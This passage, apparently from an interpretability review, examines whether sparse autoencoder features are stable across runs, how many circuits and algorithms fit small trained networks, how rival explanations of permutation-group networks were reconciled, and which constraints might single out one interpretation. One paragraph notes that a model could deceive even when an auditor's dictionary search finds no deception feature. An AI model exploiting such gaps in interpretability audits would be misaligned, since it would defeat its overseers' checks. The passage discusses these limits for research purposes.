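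Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, drop that assumption and ask only whether repeated training gives nearly the same result. They prove that it does if reconstruction is nearly perfect, the features that occur together are sufficiently distinct, and the data are varied enough. They then change the TopK design to come closer to these conditions by allowing negative coefficients, pushing features that occur together further apart, and computing the coefficients in several steps.

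Nelson and colleagues generated artificial data from a known dictionary, and on these data the average similarity of matched features rose from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia 160M, it fell from 0.81 to 0.80 with all three changes, although reconstruction improved. The best score on Pythia was 0.87, from the version whose only change was to allow negative coefficients. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the best solution. They may be right, but they built the artificial data as sums of a few directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure.

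Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that language models have one correct set of features. They assume that every vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ "atomic" features, each of which is a direction. They also assume that no combination of up to $2K$ of these directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary (set of features) with equally distinct directions can describe the vectors exactly with the same $M$ and $K$. No such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ features per vector, and one with fewer than $M$ features in total would sometimes need at least $2K$ of them for a single vector.

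The requirement that every combination occur is hard to meet. A network might represent coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, and give each colour and each shape its own direction. We can describe its vectors exactly with six features, two of which are active at a time, or with nine features, such as "red circle" and "blue square", only one of which is active at a time. The theorem does not apply because nothing in this example is both red and blue, and because each colour and shape always has the same strength. Many real-world properties are also mutually exclusive.

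A second theorem covers the more realistic case of a dictionary too small to contain every atomic feature. Under further conditions, such a dictionary should still contain the most common features, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions along which data vary most.

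The results seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's because the two teams asked different questions. Peng and colleagues asked whether the features in a small dictionary, which are mostly common ones, reappear in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries with each other, so their figure also includes the many rare features that even Peng and colleagues would not expect to be stable.

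Peng and colleagues also suggest that features may split as the dictionary grows because researchers let the SAE use too few features at a time. In a dictionary with 512 features, a feature for words that start with "a" responded to 96 percent of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature responded to only 24 percent of them, because "ab" now had its own feature. The general feature recovered in the largest dictionaries, and it did not disappear at all if the smaller SAEs could use more features at a time.

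Their theory itself leaves some features' directions undetermined, even though it determines when those features are active. For example, "dog" is active whenever "greyhound" is. We can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "greyhound" direction and increase the coefficient of "dog" to compensate. The sum stays the same, and both features are active on the same texts as before.

Several groups have tried to increase agreement by changing how SAEs learn. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* puts the features in a fixed order. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes part of the inconsistency to inaccurate coefficients, so its method computes good coefficients for each vector before every dictionary update. The paper reports much better agreement across seeds on several vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and built a new SAE from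 those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Agreement alone proves little, however, because a shared convention can also produce it, even by accident. For example, another group had successfully matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that all the SAEs had started from the same random seed, which probably accounts for some of that success. Anyone proposing a new training method therefore needs a reason to think that its additional constraints reflect something about the network.

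### What instability says about the network

A network could have privileged features even if two SAEs trained on it disagree. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can get stuck. One solution might still be better than all the others. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some SAEs also disagree because they were trained on too little data.

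Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features, those that didn't reappear reliably across seeds, did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This held even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how much less often those were active. The unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every SAE. To see how this could happen, the researchers generated artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

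This resembles the earlier example of vectors that point in every direction in a plane. The plane is a fact about the activations, but the individual directions an SAE finds in it may not be. In GPT-2, though, the region containing the unstable features was much bigger than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions was around 60 percent of the layer's, compared with about 80 percent for the stable features, so knowing that the unstable features lie in it doesn't tell us much about them.

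*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physical equations. SAEs trained with different seeds had little in common, with an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched features. But a measure of how narrowly causal effects were localized stayed about the same when the networks were retrained. The paper concludes that this localization is a property of the networks and not of any particular SAE. Although the first comparison varies the seed of the SAE and the second varies the seed of the network, they show that one can learn something stable about a network without a stable dictionary.

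Even perfect agreement between SAEs would not show that they had found the features the network uses. Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few people would call these the network's features for that reason. An SAE's loss depends only on the activations. If we kept a network's activations in one layer and replaced all the weights after it, the best dictionary for that layer would stay the same, even though the later layers might now respond to quite different directions. A unique dictionary would therefore reflect how the activations are distributed, and we would need interventions to show that the network uses the dictionary's features.

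Two different dictionaries can both be correct, as the example with the two temperatures shows. The two descriptions of the first network conflict only if each researcher adds that the network has no other features. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be right, but this does not hold for dictionaries in general.

### The strong feature hypothesis

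The claim that a network has one correct set of features is part of what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything a network computes consists of operations on linear features, and each feature stands for one concept that people can understand on its own. A complete list of features would then describe the whole network. Paulo and Belrose quote researchers who hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie.

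There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent *many* concepts as directions. For example, the Othello network has directions for "mine" and "theirs". But finding such directions, however many, does not show that networks use no other kind of representation.

There may be no natural list of simple concepts for the features to match. "Dog", for example, could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds. We can keep dividing concepts until a dictionary has a separate feature for every input it was trained on. That dictionary would reconstruct the activations perfectly but explain nothing. The nine features for coloured shapes have a milder version of this problem, because they don't show that the network treats colour and shape separately.

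Some representations may also not consist of single directions. Paulo and Belrose mention research by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with several directions, but each day then becomes a separate feature and the order of the days is lost. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs with different seeds might divide such shapes differently. If so, the SAEs would disagree partly because the hypothesis is wrong about the network.

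A deeper objection is that a network can follow a rule without representing it. In the small hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the weights carry out the rule that the answer is "yes" if the verdicts on the two pairs agree, but no activation represents that rule. Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit and argued that some of it is unavoidable. If a system needed an explicit representation of every rule it followed, it would also need a rule for using that representation, and so on without end. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, even if no part of the program represents why the move is better.

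Even an explicit variable may mean nothing to someone who looks only at the inputs that activate it. For example, a program that repeats a step five times may keep a counter, which makes sense only as part of the program. If a feature in a network worked like this counter, an automatic description based on the texts that activate it most strongly would probably miss its role.

Defenders of a single correct set of features can drop the requirement that people understand every feature and keep the rest of their view. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues does this, since its assumptions concern only sums of directions. This version is easier to test, but its defenders would still need to show that the directions account for what the network does. The experiments on embedding models measured only whether the directions recur and match known categories.

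The hypothesis matters most to an auditor who wants to rule something out. A direction that reliably tracks deception, and changes the model's behaviour when someone alters it, is useful whether or not the model has a complete set of features. But if an auditor searches a dictionary for deception and finds nothing, the model may still deceive. The dictionary may have missed the feature, as Paulo and Belrose's second SAE missed the one for court citations, or the tendency to deceive may be in the weights and correspond to no feature.

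## How many circuits and algorithms fit one trained network

To explain how a network combines its features into an answer, researchers usually propose a circuit and an algorithm that the circuit runs. They rarely know how many other proposals would have passed the same tests. A large network has too many possibilities to try them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every circuit, and counted the explanations that passed.

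### Every explanation of a small network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They searched it in two ways that correspond to how researchers work on larger networks.

One search begins with the circuit. It removes some units and connections, runs the rest on the XOR inputs, and keeps the circuit if every answer is still right. It then tries to read each remaining unit as a logic gate. A reading sets a threshold for each unit and counts activations above it as 1 and the others as 0. It must also correctly describe how each unit's value follows from the values in the previous layer. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't count as a new reading.

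The other search starts with an algorithm, a formula for XOR such as "at least one, but not both", and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. It tests each possible mapping with interchange interventions. A mapping is perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 1. To limit double counting, the search leaves out mappings that another perfect mapping already includes.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits when they started from circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 readings in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two formulas and still found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

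### Two readings of the same units

To see what such readings disagree about, it helps to look at another network of the same size, for which Méloux and colleagues list some results in full. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of its circuits uses two units in each hidden layer and has 24 readings, including these two:

| Inputs | Reading 1: unit 1 is "not both" | Reading 1: unit 2 is "neither" | Reading 2: unit 1 is "neither" | Reading 2: unit 2 is "not both" | Output |
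|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Not both" means that the inputs are not both 1, and "neither" means that both are 0. In both readings, unit 3 in the next layer checks whether "not both" implies "neither", which is false only if "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. Unit 4 checks whether at least one of those two values is 1. The output is the opposite of unit 3, so both readings give XOR.

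Units 1 and 2 can each play either role because their activations have three levels, like the voltages in Shagrir's three-level gate. The activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between when only one is 1. For unit 1, a threshold of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the other two and gives "not both". A threshold of 0.321 separates the highest level from the other two and gives "neither". The corresponding thresholds for unit 2 are 0.230 and 0.693.

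But unlike the two readings of the three-level gate, these make different predictions. Suppose we run the circuit on (0, 1) and give unit 1 the activation it has on (0, 0). Under Reading 1, "not both" is still 1, so the output should stay at 1. Under Reading 2, "neither" changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 0. The output can't be both, so at least one reading is wrong about how the circuit works. The circuit-first search accepted both readings because it never changed an activation.

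The algorithm-first search did change activations. It found twelve perfect mappings, which covered only four of 56 formulas for XOR. All twelve use unit 2 to detect whether both inputs are 1, as Reading 2 does, which is strong evidence against Reading 1.

Some of the differences among these twelve are merely verbal. For example, one formula is "not both, and at least one" and another is "not (both or neither)", and their mappings use the same units with the labels reversed. But the mappings differ on which of the other two units in the first layer detects that at least one input is 1, and interventions did not settle that.

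Many of the other readings differ only on combinations of unit values that no input produces. For example, one agrees with Reading 1 about every unit except the output, which it says is 1 only if unit 3 is 0 *and* unit 4 is 1. The two readings would give different outputs only if units 3 and 4 were both 0, which never happens. Each combination that never occurs gives the search another choice, which multiplies the number of possible readings.

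The huge totals come largely from a weak test. Across networks with three units per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found an average of 107,000 readings per network, while the algorithm-first search found 2.7 algorithms and about ten mappings. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the algorithm-first search considered fewer kinds of gate, but most of the circuit-first readings had not survived an intervention. The problem is smaller than the totals suggest, but it remains, because the algorithm-first search still found more than one mapping per network.

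### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then increased the hidden layers from two units to five, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The true numbers for circuits are higher, since the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

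In networks with three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates learned at once rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This is probably because a network with one easy task has spare units, while a network with four tasks uses more of its units. With spare units, a network can compute the same thing in several places, and a searcher can drop or reinterpret some of those places without affecting the answer.

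The experiments varied network size and the number of tasks separately, so we can't tell from them whether a language model would have many or few explanations for each task. Larger networks had more explanations, and a language model has far more units than the networks tested. But it has also learned an enormous number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each.

When Méloux and colleagues trained the networks further, to a very low error, somewhat fewer algorithms passed, but the number of mappings per algorithm stayed about the same. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had so many more interpretations that the total number of interpretations nearly tripled.

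XOR may exaggerate the problem. A circuit has to get only four answers right, and there are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, so it isn't very surprising if many fragments of a network compute the right one. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for some random networks that compute a logic gate without any training.

They trained a network on a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s. Its first layers had 784 and 128 units, but its last ones had only three, so that they could list the circuits there. They found 3,209 circuits in these last layers that reproduced the network's answers. Combining any of them with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the complete network, so it has at least as many. However, the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks, and the earlier layers may already have nearly finished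 recognizing the digit. The result shows that networks trained on more than toy datasets can also have many explanations. It gives little evidence about whether the large layers, where most of the recognition presumably happens, have many as well.

### Two explanations of networks that compose permutations

In 2023, two research teams studied the same kind of network and published different explanations of it. The network's task is to combine two permutations, or ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group $S_5$. Given permutations $x$ and $y$, the network must output $xy$, the result of doing $y$ first and then $x$. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same set-up, the network trains on a random 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs and is tested on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations that appear in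 training, so a network can do well on them only by learning the rule. The network adds a vector for $x$ to a vector for $y$, applies ReLU to a single hidden layer, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained this with representation theory, which describes the elements of a group by matrices. We can write each permutation as a five-by-five matrix of 0s and 1s, and combine two permutations by multiplying their matrices. A matrix's trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place. To test a possible answer $z$, we can combine $xy$ with the reverse of $z$. If $z$ is right, every object ends up where it started and the trace is 5; otherwise the trace is at most 3. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices of this kind (usually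 smaller ones), multiplies them, and chooses the $z$ that gives the largest trace.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) claimed to have completely reverse-engineered such networks and found a different algorithm. In their account, each hidden unit corresponds to a set of permutations called a coset, for example all those that move object 1 to place 2. The weights for $y$ depend only on where $y$ moves object 1, and the weights for $x$ depend only on which object $x$ moves to place 2. If these match, then $xy$ moves object 1 to place 2, and the two weights add up to about zero. If they don't match, the unit can activate and raise the scores of all the answers that don't move object 1 to place 2. Many such units together narrow down the answer. Stander and colleagues wrote that the earlier paper "alleges to find a different algorithm for this same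 problem".

### A circuit that explains both findings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a more detailed structure in the weights. For the standard representation of $S_5$, which uses four-by-four matrices, their formula simplifies to something one can check by hand. Give each object $k$ a number $a_k$, and let there be a hidden unit for each pair of places $i$ and $j$, with the activation

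$$u_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ a_{x^{-1}(i)} - a_{y(j)}\big).$$

Here $y(j)$ is the place to which $y$ moves object $j$, and $x^{-1}(i)$ is the one from which $x$ moves something to $i$. Apart from a constant and a scale, the score of an answer $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} u_{z(j),\,j}.$$

If $z = xy$, the two numbers in every comparison are the same, so all five activations and the score are 0. If $z$ is wrong, the five numbers are compared with the same numbers in a different order. The total is the same in both orders, so at least one position must now hold a larger number, which makes the score negative. For example, let the numbers be 1 to 5, let $y$ swap the first two objects, and let $x$ leave everything in place. The right answer, $z = y$, then scores 0, while the wrong answer that leaves everything in place scores −1.

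Both earlier findings hold in this circuit. The part of each activation that comes from $y$ depends only on where $y$ moves one object, as Stander and colleagues found. Each part is also a weighted sum of the entries of a permutation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a unit's weights for one input have the form they describe if and only if both patterns hold. The two explanations are therefore compatible as descriptions of the weights.

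Both explanations of how the network gets its answer were incomplete. Stander and colleagues described a pattern in the units' weights but did not specify the weights any further, and many weights that fit the pattern would make a network perform badly. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how ReLU could multiply two matrices. The last step of their explanation also isn't quite right, because the scores in the circuit aren't traces. A wrong answer's score drops more if the answer mixes up objects with very different numbers, whereas the trace depends only on how many objects it mixes up. This may be why, for one $S_5$ network they report, their explanation accounted for over 99.9 percent of the variance in the input and output weights but only 59 percent of the variance in the scores.

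The circuit also explains why networks learn one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a question the earlier papers left open. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the more common representation and at least 100 for the other.

### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Finding a more detailed pattern doesn't by itself show that the pattern explains the network's success. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore turned explanations into proofs about accuracy. We can measure a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 14,400 pairs, but if we understand it, we should be able to guarantee a certain accuracy with less work.

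The program uses an explanation to build an idealized version of the network, and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in that version. It then works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also get the pair right. The program is not allowed to assume that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can make the guarantee useless but cannot make it false.

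Their own explanation saves work because, in the idealized network, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair. Changing $x$ and $y$ only changes which answer gets which score, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Running a network on every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof based on their circuit took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. They report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

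In many of the networks where the proof failed, the explanation turned out to be wrong. Some of these networks used different numbers $a_k$ for different units, and others lacked some of the pairs of places. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The failures show that networks trained in the same way on the same task can end up with different circuits.

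The total failure of the coset program is weaker evidence, because turning an informal explanation into a program requires choices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions about what the explanation leaves unspecified may have been too pessimistic. All the networks they examined did have the coset pattern.

Stander and colleagues changed parts of their networks and found effects consistent with their explanation, the coset algorithm. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same changes to a network that could not be using that algorithm, the effects went in the same direction. So these interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results Stander and colleagues found were little evidence for it.

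The dispute ended, to the extent that it has, because someone found an explanation that implies the observations behind both of the others and makes a strong prediction about the network's accuracy. This is encouraging, since more careful work reduced the number of plausible explanations. But a guarantee of high accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. A different idealized network might be equally close to the real one and allow an equally short proof.

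### When two explanations count as the same

To count a network's explanations, we need to know when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. For example, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent by this definition, provided that we may swap labels.

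To allow for approximate equivalence, they define a distance. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of all the ways in which a given network architecture could implement the interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, under whatever mappings we have decided to permit. Then

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in I_1}\ \inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\ \ \sup_{G \in I_2}\ \inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\Big),$$

where $d(F,G)$ measures how much the values inside two implementations differ. In words, we take the implementation of either interpretation that is furthest from any implementation of the other, and measure how far away it is. The interpretations are $\varepsilon$-equivalent if this distance is less than $\varepsilon$.

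By this standard, the coset pattern and the matrix pattern are not equivalent, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues describe possible weights that fit only one of them. But the same trained networks contain both patterns. Two inequivalent explanations can therefore both be true of one network, so counting inequivalent explanations does not measure how many of them conflict.

Whether two readings count as the same interpretation depends on which mappings we permit. Readings 1 and 2 of the XOR circuit describe the same algorithm but assign its roles to different units. They are the same interpretation with two locations if we permit both assignments, but different interpretations if each role has to stay in its own unit.

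Sun and Toneva also show that we have to fix the level of detail at which we compare networks. Any two networks with the same outputs share the trivial interpretation that they turn these inputs into these outputs, so if matching at *some* level were enough, all networks with the same outputs would run the same algorithm. Comparing the networks in full detail doesn't help either if we allow every mapping. A single real number can encode arbitrarily many other numbers, so if each network has one unused variable, we can store a complete description of the other network in it and translate back and forth. This is another version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted mappings.

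The same proof uses a network that runs two others side by side and averages their outputs. Both explanations of this network are correct, so looking for a test that eliminates one would be a mistake.

Their main results relate equivalence to something we can measure, namely how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's. Call the error of the best such map $d_{\text{repr}}$. Under several assumptions, the distance between two interpretations satisfies

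$$d(A_1,A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta,$$

and if the interpretations are $\varepsilon$-equivalent, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, and $\Delta$ bounds how much the two networks' outputs differ. The terms $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ bound how far each layer's activations are from a linear function of the output, and how far the output is from a linear function of each layer's activations. The error $\omega$ accounts for information about the circuit that can't be recovered from the activations, and $L$ bounds how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations.

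Sun and Toneva describe similar activations as necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but their bounds are weaker than that suggests. Even when two networks have identical activations and outputs, the upper bound contains $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2$. These terms are large for any interpretation that networks can implement in very different ways, which includes most interesting algorithms. The lower bound is a more serious problem because any two interpretations satisfy it. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that $d_{\text{repr}}$ never exceeds $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, so the right-hand side is never above zero.

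The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. A score near 1 means this comparison can't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

The researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers of different shapes and sizes. Pairs of transformers that ran the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs that ran different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs in which one sorted and the other counted. Since the researchers knew which program each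 transformer ran, this is good evidence that the score depends on the algorithms, and even that it reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

Real language models have no such key. On indirect object identification, which Sutter and colleagues also used, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in a family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to this task.

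Even a reliable score would only show that two networks have the same explanation. If a small model matched a large one, researchers could save a great deal of work by studying the small one instead, but they would still have to choose among all the circuits and algorithms that fit the small model.

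## Constraints that could single out one interpretation

When several interpretations of a network pass the same tests, we need some further reason to prefer one of them. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed constraints that might help, although most of them had brains, languages or waterfalls in mind rather than neural networks. We can test each constraint on two mappings. It should presumably exclude the artificial mapping for the two-bit XOR network, under which the network seems to compute "$a$ or $b$" because we picked suitable vectors for combinations that never occur normally. It should also allow the rotation under which a trained network matches the both-equalities algorithm. If a constraint did both and left the researcher nothing to choose, it would answer the charge that interpretations are user-relative.

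### Simplicity

The XOR mapping looks contrived, so an obvious response is to prefer simpler mappings. Tyler Millhouse turned this idea into a formal criterion in 2019. He treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the states of the physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps inputs to the machine to interventions on the system. The machine's counterfactuals must have true counterparts in the system. Among the interpretations that achieve this, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

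$$K_U(\varphi) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = \varphi\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a programming language, and $U(p) = \varphi$ means that the program $p$ computes the mapping $\varphi$ in that language.

Putnam's rock illustrates the argument for the criterion. To read a long computation into the rock, we have to list which of its states count as A and which as B, and the list grows with every minute, so the information about the computation is in our list rather than in the rock. By contrast, a short rule about voltages covers every calculation a pocket calculator will ever do.

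But the length of a program depends on the language. If a language had a built-in command for the XOR mapping, a few bits would be enough to specify it. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(\varphi) - K_V(\varphi)| \le c \quad \text{for every } \varphi.$$

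The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If it is 10,000 bits, and one mapping is over 20,000 bits longer than another in $U$, then it is also longer in $V$. For a rock that supposedly runs a word processor, the difference in length is so large that no ordinary choice of language would change which mapping is shorter.

The gap in the XOR example is tiny. The mapping is artificial mostly because of the four vectors we had to add, (2, 0), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). These are eight whole numbers between 0 and 4, which take about 19 bits to write down. Changing the language could easily reverse a difference that small.

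The gap need not grow much with the task. With twenty input bits instead of two, there would be over a million inputs and just as many combinations that never occur normally, but we wouldn't need to list the vectors for them. A program could go through the combinations one by one, run the algorithm to find the right output, and pick the first unused vector that makes the network produce it. If the program can consult the network, it need not be much longer than the algorithm, however many inputs there are.

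The plausible mapping, on the other hand, isn't especially short. A rotation of a sixteen-unit layer has 120 independent angles, which take 1,920 bits to write down at 16 bits each. We could shorten this by giving the program that searches for the rotation instead, but then we would be comparing two short programs, and their lengths might again differ by less than $c$.

Simplicity also can't determine how detailed an interpretation should be. An algorithm that solves the whole task in one step needs no mapping for intermediate variables, so it would always count as the simplest. Someone therefore has to choose which interpretations to compare, as well as which language to use. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every mapping, so researchers rely on rougher measures, such as the number of layers in an alignment map.

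### The cost of decoding

The program that finds vectors for the artificial mapping is short, but running it takes a lot of computation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Someone could translate a chess position into a state of the water, wait, and translate a later state into a move. But if the translation itself works out the move, we could get the move just as quickly without the waterfall. Aaronson concludes that such a claim is meaningful only if the translation takes less computation than solving the problem directly.

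This excludes the vector-finding program, which runs the algorithm for every combination and so solves the task before using the network. The XOR mapping is a less obvious case, because a single unit could read "$a$ or $b$" off the hidden layer by checking whether the two activations add up to more than one half. The mapping does its own computing only in the other direction, where turning a swapped combination back into activations requires knowing whether the network should output 0 or 1. The constraint must therefore apply to both directions. Control tasks and similar checks on decoders test only how a concept is read, so they would miss the problem.

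The rotation for the both-equalities algorithm passes in both directions. It takes 256 multiplications and can't compute by itself whether two objects match, because no threshold on a weighted sum of their numbers separates matching pairs from different ones, so the network must have done at least part of the comparison. The largest reversible network that Sutter and colleagues used as a map had ten layers, which is probably enough to do the whole task.

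Aaronson's argument works best for problems that quickly become harder as they grow, such as chess on larger boards. A trained network has a fixed size, and XOR is so easy that almost any useful decoder could solve it. We therefore have to choose how to measure the decoder's computation, such as by counting layers or multiplications, and how much to allow. A reasonable limit is again what the next layer can compute.

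Even with a strict limit, many mappings remain. Rotating a layer towards a direction that the network uses takes exactly as much computation as rotating it towards any other. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues described are linear, so reading them takes as little computation as reading grammatical number.

### Natural properties

To measure how simple an interpretation is or how much computation it takes, we need to know which operations count as basic. David Lewis argued in papers from 1983 and 1984 that the world itself settles a question of this kind, because some properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, whatever language we speak. Physics aims to discover the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. Lewis replied to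 Putnam's permutation argument that a correct interpretation must fit what people say and, as far as possible, assign natural properties to their words. "Directly to the left of" then refers to the ordinary spatial relation and not to a list of pairs.

Suppose a layer holds two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and someone prefers to describe it with $y_1 = [x_1 \neq x_2]$ and $y_2 = x_2$. The definition of $y_1$ compares two other variables, but this doesn't make $y_1$ more artificial than $x_1$, because someone who starts with the new variables would define $x_1$ the same way, as $[y_1 \neq y_2]$. The definitions are equally long, so we can choose between the pairs only if we have a prior reason to count one as natural.

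Physics gives little reason to call one unit's activation more natural than the sum of two units' activations. In a computer, an activation is a pattern of electric charges in memory cells, and the cells that hold it can change from one run to the next. A physical definition of one activation would therefore be about as complicated as a physical definition of the sum. If anything in a network is natural, it must be natural relative to the network's arithmetic.

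A network's arithmetic suggests more than one way to choose between units and directions when interpreting it. Individual units seem special where the network applies ReLU to them, but all directions may be equally natural in a transformer's residual stream. This choice leads to different interpretations, since the both-equalities algorithm matched the trained network only when its variables could correspond to directions.

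The distance between vectors is another possible constraint. Later layers tend to respond similarly to vectors that are close together, so we might count a variable as natural if it groups nearby vectors. In the trained network, "same" and "different" would then be more natural than the value of the first object, because a variable for that value has to separate vectors that are almost identical. But I find no comparable argument for a particular way of measuring distance, and stretching some axes would change which vectors are close.

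If Lewis is right, naturalness doesn't depend on the interpreter. But a researcher would still have little basis for deciding which properties of a transformer are natural.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

Even without knowing which coordinates are natural, we can ask which changes of coordinates leave an interpretation intact. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) answers this for concepts spread over several coordinates, called a block. Some learning methods provably recover each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it. For example, one training run might describe an object's position by its horizontal and vertical distances from a corner, and another by its total distance and an angle. The paper examines whether interventions on the block still mean the same thing after such a change.

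They make three assumptions:

1. The coordinates form a deterministic causal model, and each coordinate belongs to exactly one block.
2. Each concept has its own block, and its value depends only on that block.
3. Every intervention sets one or more complete blocks to fixed values.

Under these assumptions, they prove that a reversible change of coordinates $T$ preserves *every* causal abstraction built on the blocks if and only if

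$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

where $D$ rewrites each block separately and $\sigma$ only moves coordinates to new positions. We also have to keep track of which concept belongs to which coordinates after the move.

One of their examples of a change that fails replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_1 = [x_1 \neq x_2]$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the old coordinates means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ in the new ones. The new value of $y_1$ depends on the current value of $y_2$, so we are no longer setting a variable to a fixed value. We also need both new coordinates to work out $x_1$, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks.

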